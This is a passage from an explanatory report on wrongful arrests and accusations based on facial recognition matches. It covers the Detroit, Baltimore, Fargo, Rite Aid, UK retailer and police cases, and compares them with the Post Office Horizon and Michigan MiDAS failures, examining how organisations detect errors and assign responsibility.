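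The police often then tell the court about the line-up but not about the face search behind it, a practice Rouse calls "witness-washing". A judge who reads that a witness picked the suspect from six photographs will assume that the choice deserves the weight in the left-hand column of the table, rather than the lower weight in the right-hand column. Press gives the example of Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man whom police arrested over thefts in Louisiana. The warrant did not mention a face search, and his lawyer learned of it only by hearing an officer call Reid a "positive match".

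### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Its police may not arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match and a line-up, and they may not hold the line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

The second limit changes the order of the checks. Suppose the police have 100 innocent lookalikes and go straight to line-ups, where witnesses pick 40% of them. Forty people are then in danger of arrest. If officers first check where each person was, and this clears 80 of them, only 20 reach a line-up and about eight are in danger. The rule also stops officers from treating the line-up as corroboration. Nathan Freed Wessler, the ACLU lawyer who represented Williams, told Press that officers commonly did this.

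Psychologists had already recommended something similar for all line-ups. In *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, Wells, Kovera and colleagues (2020) advise police to have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before showing a witness that person's picture. They also recommend that the officer running the line-up not know which picture shows the suspect, so that the officer cannot hint at the answer. The witness may still pick an innocent lookalike.

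There is little public evidence of how well Detroit's limits have worked. A lack of new scandals would prove little, since one known wrongful arrest elsewhere took nearly five years to become public. The settlement ordered an audit of cases going back to 2017, but it mostly covers cases from before the limits. To evaluate the limits, the city would have to publish how many people found through a face search later appeared in a line-up, what evidence officers had against each beforehand, and how many others found through a search were cleared by such evidence before a line-up.

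The limits also depend on what officers count as independent evidence. Even an identification by somebody who knows the suspect may not be independent.

### The probation officer who recognised Alonzo Sawyer

On 26 March 2022, a man punched a bus driver near Baltimore and stole her phone. An analyst at a county prosecutor's office ran a face search on a grainy still of the attacker and settled on Alonzo Sawyer. The attacker's cap and hood partly hid his face in the image. Press describes the rest of the case in detail.

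Three days after the attack, Sawyer's probation officer received a police bulletin with pictures of the attacker. He replied that the man looked like Sawyer but he wasn't certain. A detective then visited him with the video, and the officer signed a document identifying Sawyer. Asking an acquaintance makes sense because people are much better at recognising faces they know, but Sawyer says the two had met only twice and that he wore a mask both times. Sawyer's wife says the probation officer told her that the police, while showing him the video, had suggested the attacker was Sawyer. The officer declined to answer Press's questions, so this is only her account.

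Police arrested Sawyer on 31 March. Over that day and the next, they carried out three more checks:

| Check | Source of the information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probation officer, before the arrest | Two meetings with Sawyer, plus the pictures and video | Identified Sawyer after first being unsure |
| Search of the house where Sawyer was staying | Physical evidence | None of the attacker's clothes |
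| Interview with Sawyer's sister-in-law | Her memory of that morning | Sawyer was asleep on her couch before the attack, and still there more than an hour after it |
| Line-up with the bus driver | Her memory of the attacker | "Not the person who assaulted me" |

Only one check supported the match, and in that one the police may have suggested the answer. The other checks have weaknesses too, since a relative may lie to protect a suspect, a guilty man can throw away his clothes, and victims sometimes fail to recognise their attackers. But the bus driver had no apparent reason to protect Sawyer, and three separate sources all counted against the match.

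A judge saw the sister-in-law's statement but refused to change Sawyer's bail terms, so he stayed in jail. Sawyer's wife then drove to the probation officer's office with photographs of her husband, and on 5 April the officer emailed the police to say he had doubts. Sawyer left jail a few days later. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 29 April, four weeks after the victim had rejected the identification. The local state's attorney told Press that his office had dismissed the case "pretty quickly" once doubts arose. Police later arrested a man about 20 years younger and seven inches shorter than Sawyer.

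Press attributes the officers' behaviour to automation bias, but also suggests that they may have trusted the probation officer's confirmation. Both could be true. Either way, Sawyer's story shows that independent checks aren't enough if officers can disregard the results. A department could require a supervisor to explain in writing why an arrest or detention should go ahead after a victim has said the suspect is the wrong person.

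A guilty plea could have hidden the mistake permanently. Sawyer faced up to 25 years in prison and told Press that he would have taken a plea deal if his wife had not intervened. His plea would have looked like the strongest confirmation of all, even though he would have entered it out of fear of the sentence.

### The jailing of Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent 163 days in jail in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Four offices handled the case before her arrest: the West Fargo police, the Fargo police, the State's Attorney and a judge. If each had independently caught 80% of wrong matches, only one in 625 would have got past all four.

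In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID to take money from several banks in the Fargo area. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case. According to A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), they ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which compares faces with billions of pictures, many from the internet. The search flagged Lipps, and West Fargo police passed her name to Fargo's detectives.

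The detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the banks' surveillance photographs, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* adds that they thought those photographs had gone through the state's own system. The mistake mattered because anyone's picture can appear on a fake ID, so even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card, not who had stood at the bank counter.

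A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence photo and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed*. This check at least used pictures of the thief. However, the comparison was not blind, because the search had already singled Lipps out. Her lawyers argue that her build, facial features and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the video.

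Lipps's account of the search differs somewhat from Zibolski's. She claims that the detective had results from both a West Fargo analyst and the state's intelligence centre, as Carmenaty (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*. If she is right, two agencies had pointed to the same woman. But if both had searched with the photograph from the fake ID, the second search would have repeated the first one's central mistake.

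The file reached the State's Attorney on 2 June. By 1 July, prosecutors had charged Lipps with eight felonies, and a judge had issued a warrant and authorised her extradition. When the case became public, Zibolski pointed to these approvals. He said that both the prosecutor and the judge had reviewed the evidence for probable cause, and called it "the criminal justice system at work" (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*).

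Zibolski had a point, since prosecutors and judges don't work for the police and can refuse a weak case. But they depend on the police for information, and a judge can't tell that a match came from the wrong photograph unless the file records it. According to Lipps, the detective did not disclose this or explain that a match is only a lead.

The West Fargo police, who had run the search, charged nobody in their own case because they did not have enough evidence against any person of interest. This suggests that an officer who looked critically at the same match could see how weak it was. Fargo's detectives received the name from West Fargo but went ahead without the same caution.

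On 14 July, a US Marshals task force arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Tennessee authorities first dealt with probation violation issues, so the match may not account for all 108 days. In North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

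According to the police timeline, nobody in the Fargo department knew she was in custody until 5 December, 144 days after her arrest. Her court-appointed lawyer had meanwhile asked for her bank records. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that they showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the thief was in Fargo. The lawyer told prosecutors about the evidence on 12 December, and a detective interviewed her a week later. She left jail on Christmas Eve. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she had lost her home, car and dog by then.

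### Fargo's admissions, new rules and defence

In March 2026, Zibolski first said his officers had used the right safeguards. A week later, on 24 March, he told reporters that the department had made mistakes. He said he had only just learned where the match came from and had then sent the surveillance photographs to the state's system. He called the case largely a training problem, in which detectives had "overlooked" steps that a supervisor might have suggested. He apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

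The department issued a written policy the next day. Like the lead-only rules elsewhere, Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) forbids arrests based solely on a match, but it also requires specific steps:

- A supervisor must approve each search, and officers should submit every probe image from the incident.
- Only approved centres, such as the state's or the FBI's, may run the search. Officers may not use other police agencies.
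- The investigator must record who ran the search, how many leads it produced and what else supports the identification, such as phone data or bank records.
- Before the case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match.

These rules address most of what went wrong. A supervisor who asked for Lipps's bank records in June 2025 could have prevented the arrest. A full set of probe images would have included the surveillance stills. The ban on searches by other police agencies is a weaker protection, because a state centre can also search with the wrong picture, and Lipps says the state centre did flag her. The policy does not mention line-ups, so a supervisor might accept one as independent evidence. It requires monthly audits of searches and their outcomes, which could show whether officers follow the rules.

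Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million on 15 September 2026. Her five claims include unlawful arrest and malicious prosecution. She alleges that the department had no policy, training or supervision for facial recognition at the time, and that the detective ignored evidence in her favour, including that she had no unexplained money.

The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently. It also argues that it doesn't run facial recognition software and relied on other agencies' results, according to CaraComp's *Fargo Facial Recognition* (2026). That accurately describes how the match reached Fargo, but it doesn't explain why detectives there didn't find out which photograph West Fargo had used. The judge had not ruled by early December.

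Fargo has never formally cleared Lipps. Prosecutors dismissed the charges "without prejudice", which allows them to charge her again (FOX 9, *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*). Zibolski said police had arrested somebody else in connection with the fraud. His interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, told A&E Crime + Investigation that the original investigation "could have been more complete", but that prosecutors might still refile the charges. One of her lawyers told Ratanpal that they had asked for but not received a specific admission that she was not involved (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

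### Checks that use different information

A check can expose a wrong match if its result doesn't depend on how the candidate looks. Lipps's bank records were such a check. They showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee, 1,200 miles from the thief, and would have shown the same no matter how closely the two looked alike.

Police can obtain phone location records with a warrant without alerting the suspect. Like bank records, which show only that somebody used a card, these records show where a phone was but not who was carrying it. A guilty person could leave both the phone and the card with a friend. But if the phone was in another state for the whole period of several thefts, and was used to make its owner's usual calls, that would be strong evidence against a match.

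The strength of an alibi depends on who provides it. Sawyer's sister-in-law gave useful evidence, but an employer's record made before anyone knew about the investigation would have been stronger. Officers should also ask about alibis early, because memories fade and shops delete their footage. Less than a week after the attack, Sawyer could not say with confidence where he had been all that day, and Lipps had to account for days more than seven months earlier.

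Physical evidence can show whether a suspect is the culprit, if the culprit left any. Wessler says that police had the thief's fingerprints and DNA in the Lipps case. If so, they could have compared them with hers. A mismatch is most informative when the sample certainly came from the thief. A fingerprint on the fake ID would be much more useful than one on a bank counter, which any customer could have left.

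Some of the best evidence may already be in the file, because a description that officers recorded before the face search can't have been influenced by it. Woodruff's pregnancy conflicted with the description of the carjacker, and Dillon lived too far away to be the restaurant's regular customer. An investigator could write down the details from the file before opening the candidate list and then check each candidate against them.

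A second reviewer can also help if nobody tells them about the match. One of Lipps's lawyers, Eric Rice, suggests that Fargo should have shown witnesses her picture among those of other people. That might have cleared her, but a witness picking her would have added little evidence, for the same reason as in Detroit. Fargo could instead have given the surveillance video and photographs of several similar-looking women to an examiner who did not know which woman the software had chosen. The examiner might have noticed differences in build or tattoos, but even after a blind comparison, investigators still need to find out where the suspect was.

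## How an organisation finds out that its system is wrong

Fargo police learned of Angela Lipps's alibi only because her lawyer took her bank records to the prosecutors. If she had pleaded guilty to get out of jail, the police would have had no reason to doubt the face match, and might have trusted the next match more.

Over-reliance lasts where errors leave no record. A police force that never hears of its wrong matches has no reason to raise its threshold, retest its reviewers or check more alibis. To correct itself, an organisation has to meet three conditions:

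1. Staff record what the system reported, what they did about it and whether it turned out to be right.
2. The people affected know that the system played a part and can contest the result.
3. Somebody outside the chain of people who produced the result and acted on it examines the records.

An organisation needs both a log of the software's matches and complaints from people who know when a match is wrong. Staff who believe a wrong match will record it as right, so the log needs correcting, often by the people the software identified. A single complaint looks like an isolated mistake unless the log shows that many other people have made the same complaint. The managers who chose the system may prefer not to count the complaints.

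### Why counting only successes hides every error

Suppose an agency acts on 1,000 matches a year, and staff record an outcome only when a match leads to a confession or conviction. Suppose also that this happens for 60% of the correct matches and none of the wrong ones.

| Wrong matches, out of 1,000 | Successes on file | Errors on file | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 594 | 0 | 0% |
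| 300 | 420 | 0 | 0% |
| 900 | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The agency records no errors whether its system is excellent or nearly useless. Only the number of successes changes, and a manager with nothing to compare it with can't tell that 60 successes is a poor result. An innocent person who pleads guilty would even count as a success.

Most organisations record some errors, but fewer than they make. Let w be the share of matches that are wrong, a the share of correct matches whose outcome staff record, and b the share of wrong matches whose outcome they record. The measured error rate is then

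w × b / (w × b + (1 − w) × a)

If staff record correct and wrong matches equally often, the agency measures the true error rate. But an arrest generates paperwork, while an officer who lets a wrongly matched person go may write nothing down. If half of all matches are wrong, and staff record 60% of the correct ones but only 6% of the wrong ones, the measured error rate is about 9%.

An agency could avoid this without following up every match, by picking 300 at random and finding out who each person really was. If 60 of the 300 matches were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 15% and 25%. A small random sample is more useful here than thousands of records that staff chose to complete. The follow-up has to rely on something other than the faces, such as identity documents.

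### How Rite Aid used its alerts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran facial recognition for nearly eight years without finding out how often it was wrong. The allegation is in the complaint attached to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The FTC sued Rite Aid in December 2023 and announced a settlement at the same time. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court tested them. Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) quotes the company as saying it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and had used the technology in a limited number of stores.

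According to the complaint, Rite Aid used the software in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020 to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The company trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", meaning additions to the watchlist. The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and Rite Aid generally kept their pictures indefinitely. Many of the pictures were stills from security cameras or photos taken on staff phones, and did not meet the company's own standards for lighting and pose.

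When a customer's face matched an entry, staff received an alert on a company phone. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, but usually not the similarity score, so a match that barely cleared the threshold looked the same as a strong one. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

As a check, the company required staff to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking anyone to leave. But by July 2020 most entries had no name. Staff recorded thousands of occasions when they asked a customer to leave because of a nameless entry.

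When alerts came with instructions only to observe a customer or offer service, Rite Aid staff recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. Company policy called for an hour or two of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that staff had received it, and the training materials barely mentioned that an alert could be wrong.

### What Rite Aid never tested or recorded

In its contract, Rite Aid's first supplier disclaimed any responsibility for misidentifications. Rite Aid did not ask whether anyone had tested the software and did not measure false alerts during its pilot. When it changed supplier, it again asked for no test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed the reaction of the media and customers as the only risk.

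The first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. Even if all the other alerts had been correct, the error rate could have been anywhere from zero to about two-thirds.

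The FTC could still find signs of error in Rite Aid's own data, without comparing any faces:

| Pattern in the alerts | Why it suggests errors |
|---|---|
| One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country | Nobody visits that many shops in that many cities in five days |
| More than 2,000 alerts came shortly before or after a distant alert for the same entry | One person could not plausibly have been in both places |
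| More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had made the entry | Some shoplifters travel, but probably not this many |
| An entry from the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles | Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these, and every one was a "Bad Match" |

The Bronx entry alone accounted for nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts over about two months. A weekly list of the entries with the most alerts would have revealed it. Deleting that picture would have prevented hundreds of probable errors, but the company left it active.

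The complaint gives no overall error rate, and the records are too incomplete for anyone to calculate one. The FTC naturally chose striking examples, so other entries may have worked much better. But the incomplete records also left Rite Aid with no reliable way to show in its defence that most alerts were right.

### Whom the errors harmed

Rite Aid prioritised what it called "urban" stores and stores along public transport routes for facial recognition. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. A store in an area where white people were not the largest group was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as a store in an area where they were.

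Higher theft in those areas might explain this pattern, but the complaint gives no figures. Low similarity scores, which suggest weaker matches, were also significantly more common among alerts from stores in mainly Black or Asian areas and among alerts for entries with typically female names. Rite Aid never checked whether its error rates differed by race or sex.

Rite Aid staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother missed work to look after her. In another store, staff called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave, although the watchlist picture showed what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Anyone who compared the two pictures should have caught that error, so the software alone is hard to blame.

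Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed staff not to reveal it to them or the media, so customers could not easily contest a match. Some complained anyway, and several said they believed staff had stopped them because of their race. A customer who didn't know about the software was unlikely to suspect that a bad watchlist picture was the cause. The programme ended in July 2020, the same month the news agency Reuters published an investigation of it.

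### What the order requires

The order, which a judge signed in February 2024, bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in its shops or on its websites. It also requires the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them.

The conditions for any later system are more useful to other organisations than the ban, because they describe how to find errors. Rite Aid would have to test the system every year in conditions like actual use, and check the results against other evidence, such as identity documents. Staff would have to record whether each alert was wrong and what they did about it. At least once a month, the company would have to find and remove watchlist pictures linked to two or more errors. Under that rule, the Bronx entry would have lasted a few weeks at most.

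The order also gives customers a way to object. Rite Aid would have to notify people when it put them on a watchlist or took harmful action against them because of an alert, with exceptions for safety. It would have to acknowledge each complaint within seven days and investigate whether the alert was wrong. When the FTC announced the settlement, it stressed that the company would have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

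The order is weaker on outside scrutiny. It requires independent assessors to examine Rite Aid's information security every two years, according to the FTC's advice to other businesses. But the company would assess its own use of facial recognition each year and report to its board, although the FTC could demand the records. Nobody will learn how well these rules work at Rite Aid, because the company went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025.

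### Shared watchlists in British shops

Some British retailers now share their watchlists. The company Facewatch runs the best-known scheme. A subscribing shop uploads a picture of somebody it suspects of theft or violence, and cameras in other subscribing shops can then raise an alert when that person walks in. Retailers have good reason to want this, since a thief banned from one shop can go to the next, and thieves sometimes attack staff. But if one shop adds a customer by mistake, the other shops can flag that customer too.

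The BBC has reported two similar cases with different causes at the discount chain Home Bargains. In 2024 it described a woman it called Sara, who had gone in to buy chocolate. Staff told her she was a thief, searched her bag and made her leave. Facewatch later acknowledged that the facial recognition software had matched her with somebody else.

In 2025 the BBC reported that staff had made Danielle Horan leave two Home Bargains shops in Manchester. The facial recognition software had identified her correctly, but a shop had put her on the watchlist for allegedly stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls, which she had paid for.

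A log of false matches would include Sara's case but leave out both of Horan's alerts, because the software recognised her correctly and the mistake was her entry on the watchlist. More accurate software would have made Horan's position worse by recognising her more reliably in every shop. A retailer therefore needs to check why each person was put on the watchlist as well as whether the faces match. The order against Rite Aid also requires a reasonable basis for every entry.

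The ICO, the data protection regulator, investigated Facewatch and concluded in 2023 that the company had a legitimate purpose. By then, the company had agreed to changes, including a focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences. A single disputed purchase of toilet rolls is hard to reconcile with that focus.

The supermarket chain Asda also tested live facial recognition in five Greater Manchester stores in 2025. It connected the system to its existing security cameras so that guards received an alert as soon as there was a match. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO in response.

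In 2021 the ICO examined a group of organisations that used or planned to use live facial recognition in public places and found that none fully complied with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Investigation of organisations using live facial recognition technology in public spaces*. That finding is old and concerns legal compliance, so it does not show how often shops accuse the wrong person, and neither do two well-publicised mistakes. For that, retailers would have to publish how many alerts they acted on and how many of those they later found to be wrong, including alerts for people who should never have been on the list.

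### The Post Office and the presumption that computers are right

The gravest British case of people trusting a computer over the person accused involved an accounting system, not facial recognition. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, supplied by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, generally had to cover any cash shortfall with their own money. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to the system, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

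The law made these cases difficult to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended scrapping this rule because computers had become so common and complex that it was a burden on prosecutors, and because it did little to expose faults. After Parliament repealed the rule, courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

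This presumption is sensible for many machines. A driver who fails a breath test should not escape conviction by demanding proof that every component worked. But the presumption is fair only if the defendant could find evidence of a fault if there was one. Subpostmasters saw only the figures on the screen, and many later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble.

Fujitsu's engineers recorded faults in a database called the Known Error Log, so Horizon partly met the first condition for correction. But the log did little good while the people accused couldn't see it. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the Post Office at first resisted handing it over. The judge, Peter Fraser, eventually found that bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the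 earth is flat".

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 people. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with its Horizon accounting software, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. The courts should have provided an outside check, but for years the legal presumption that computers work correctly gave them little reason to examine the software.

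Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by law in 2024 but did not change the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform it. One difficulty is deciding which evidence a reform should cover, since few people want courts to examine the software behind every text message or photograph. The presumption still applied when the call for evidence closed that April, and changing it would need further decisions by ministers and Parliament.

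Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021) suggest a compromise in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence*. Anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, audits and security standards, and would have to prove that the record was reliable only if these raised doubts. For most well-run systems this should take little work, because the organisation would already have the documents. This disclosure would have given subpostmasters the log they needed.

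### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with other records, such as the earnings that employers reported. People had to disprove its computer-generated accusations before any court was involved. A US appeals court described the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

Employers reported earnings by quarter, and MiDAS could spread the total evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose somebody earned $6,500 in January, lost their job and claimed benefits in March. Their earnings would be recorded as $500 a week, so they would seem to have been working while claiming, even though both the wages and the claim were legitimate.

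When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any human decision. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan's case resembles that of an agency that counts only its successes, except that Michigan counted a failure to reply to its questionnaire as a success. The agency recorded people who never saw the questionnaire as detected fraudsters, so its records would have shown more fraud as more people failed to reply, whatever the reason.

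Lawsuits and political pressure eventually made the agency recheck its decisions. By its own figures, about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were about 44% of some 22,600 findings that staff had helped make. In all, the agency had wrongly accused people in roughly 44,000 cases.

The error rate may have been lower when staff took part because they caught some mistakes, or because they handled different kinds of cases. It was still 44%, so involving staff does not guarantee accurate decisions. The agency could have discovered the problem early by phoning a few dozen of the people it had accused. With 85% of findings wrong, a random sample of 30 would have included about 25 errors.

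### Why better algorithms would not be enough

Horizon kept accounts, and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. Neither depended on machine learning, which modern facial recognition uses. In both cases, officials treated the output as established fact, the accused had to disprove it, and the organisation controlled the records that could have helped them. Rite Aid's customers faced a similar problem. Replacing a poor face-matching algorithm with a better one would reduce errors but would not help the people it still misidentified. A law that covered only "artificial intelligence" might also fail to cover a future system like Horizon.

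Outcome records are especially important for facial recognition. Once somebody notices that MiDAS spreads earnings across a quarter, they can explain thousands of errors at once and correct the rule. A face-matching algorithm has no such rule to read, and its mistakes depend on particular pairs of faces and pictures, so an organisation has to find them by checking results.

Horizon and MiDAS are famous because they failed badly, so they can't show how common such failures are. An organisation that tests its software, answers complaints and fixes an error within a week rarely makes the news. But the two cases do show that people can rely far too heavily on a computer system for years, even when it uses no facial recognition or machine learning.

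### What outsiders found when they examined British police

British police forces have more outside scrutiny than Rite Aid did. Data protection law already applied to their use of facial recognition, because face images are personal information (ICO, 2025). The ICO began its audits of that use with South Wales and Gwent, and published the results in August 2025. The auditors reported a "high level of assurance" in the two forces' procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*.

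Later audits had more mixed results. Leicestershire's police had used retrospective searches for more than ten years, and the ICO found a reasonable level of assurance at the force. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that the ICO still recommended technical training for staff in data protection roles and better documentation of how the force used the Police National Database. After auditing Leicestershire and Essex, the ICO advised every force to test routinely for discriminatory results, whether caused by the software or by the choice of people on a watchlist.

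On 18 August 2026 the ICO published its overall findings from five forces. It had made 107 recommendations, or about 21 per force, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Three of the main weaknesses affect whether a force can find its own errors:

- **Senior oversight.** Forces needed clearer accountability at the top. Without it, nobody in particular has to act when errors accumulate.
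- **Training.** Some staff needed a better understanding of their roles and responsibilities.
- **Records.** Forces needed to record what personal information they used, where it came from, how they used it and with whom they shared it.

The number of recommendations is a poor measure of how badly the forces were doing, because some were suggestions for best practice and others addressed breaches of the rules. The ICO also found that some areas met its standards and that forces were willing to change. However, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the ICO's warning that a growing number of forces were adopting live recognition with no experience of using it in public places. These forces will have to set up oversight and record-keeping while they learn to use the cameras.

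These audits examined how forces govern personal data, not whether their matches were right. A force could document every search and still not know how many led officers to the wrong person. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, came closer to checking this when it examined how investigators had used retrospective searches. Its November 2026 report found that some had not made enough enquiries before acting on a possible match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some users had also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

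A police force could have found both problems by reviewing a sample of its own searches. The poor-quality pictures would have been easier to notice, since the software could reject or flag many of them before running a search.

Outside bodies also depend on what organisations tell them. The ICO, for example, learned late about the bias in the national database's software. The Home Office's planned independent watchdog will face the same problem unless police forces have to report their errors.

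## Who answers for a wrong match, and what the rules now require

People can be responsible for a wrong match in three senses. They are causally responsible if they could have prevented the harm by acting differently, legally responsible if a court can punish them or make them pay, and organisationally responsible if they have the authority to change the procedure that let the mistake through.

These responsibilities often fall on different people. The West Fargo police, the Fargo detective, the prosecutor and the judge could each have spared Angela Lipps months in jail, so all of them are causally responsible. A detective doesn't become less responsible because a prosecutor could also have stopped the case. But Lipps is suing only the detective and the city, and only the police department's leaders can rewrite its rules.

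### How each party can point to another

Everyone who handles a match can truthfully name somebody else who should have caught the mistake. In the United States, the positions look roughly like this:

| Party | Whom it can point to | What it controlled | Position if the victim sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The police, who should corroborate every match | The default threshold and how the screen presents a score | Not a defendant in the Dillon, Osorio or Lipps suits |
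| Search operator | The detective, who received only a lead | Which candidate to pass on, and with what warning | A possible defendant, but further from the arrest |
| Detective | The operator who supplied the name, or the prosecutor who approved the case | Whether to check, and what to tell the judge | The usual defendant, who may claim qualified immunity |
| Prosecutor | The detective, who supplied the facts | Whether to file charges | Absolute immunity for the decision to charge |
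| City | The detective, who ignored its policy | Policy, training and supervision | Liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation |

In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, law professor Vagle quotes two of these deflections from the Lipps case. The software's maker said that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required", while police pointed to the use of AI tools by a "partner agency". Vagle argues that because outsiders can't inspect how the software reached its result, AI gives police an "accountability sink", a place to send blame where nobody has to answer for it.

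That argument only partly fits the Lipps case. Secret algorithms make it hard to explain why a match was wrong, but a detective can still discover the error. Asking for Lipps's bank records didn't require understanding how the software compares faces.

Shifting blame is more useful when the office blamed is immune from being sued. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to proceed against Robert Dillon was the State Attorney's, and Dillon could not sue that office for making it. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the city, two individuals and two sheriffs, but neither it nor the ACLU's amended version names a software company.

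Officers rarely pay anything, even when a lawsuit against them succeeds. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz examined civil rights payouts in dozens of American police departments and found that governments paid 99.98% of the money. Lawsuits therefore improve police work mainly by giving cities a reason to change their procedures.

A police department might skip alibi checks even when they would save the city money, as some invented figures show. Suppose each check takes $200 of a detective's time and one match in five is wrong. The police then spend $1,000 on checks for every wrong match they expose. Suppose also that only one wrongful arrest in 100 leads to a payout, of $300,000. Each wrongful arrest costs the city $3,000 on average, so checking saves money. But if payouts come from the city's legal budget and detectives' time comes from the police budget,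 the police chief has to budget only for the checks.

### Why blame settles on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it, even if that person had little control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

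One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. News reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission stressed that the equipment was good. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had kept the reactor running.

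Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to blaming them alone, when other people had decided what they could see. The same reasoning applies to a shop guard who gets an alert with no similarity score and is instructed to remove the customer. Dismissing the guard after a false accusation would leave the retailer's watchlist and instruction unchanged.

Thames Valley Police's explanations for arresting Alvi Choudhury also fit Elish's pattern, because the force first blamed biased software and later blamed the officers who had compared the pictures. But the later explanation may be more accurate, and the shift in blame doesn't show that the officers weren't at fault.

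The argument works less well for detectives. An operator at Three Mile Island had minutes to act and misleading instruments, whereas the investigator in Dillon's case had eight months to make phone calls and had plate reader results that pointed away from Dillon. Treating that investigator as a crumple zone would excuse the person best placed to prevent the arrest.

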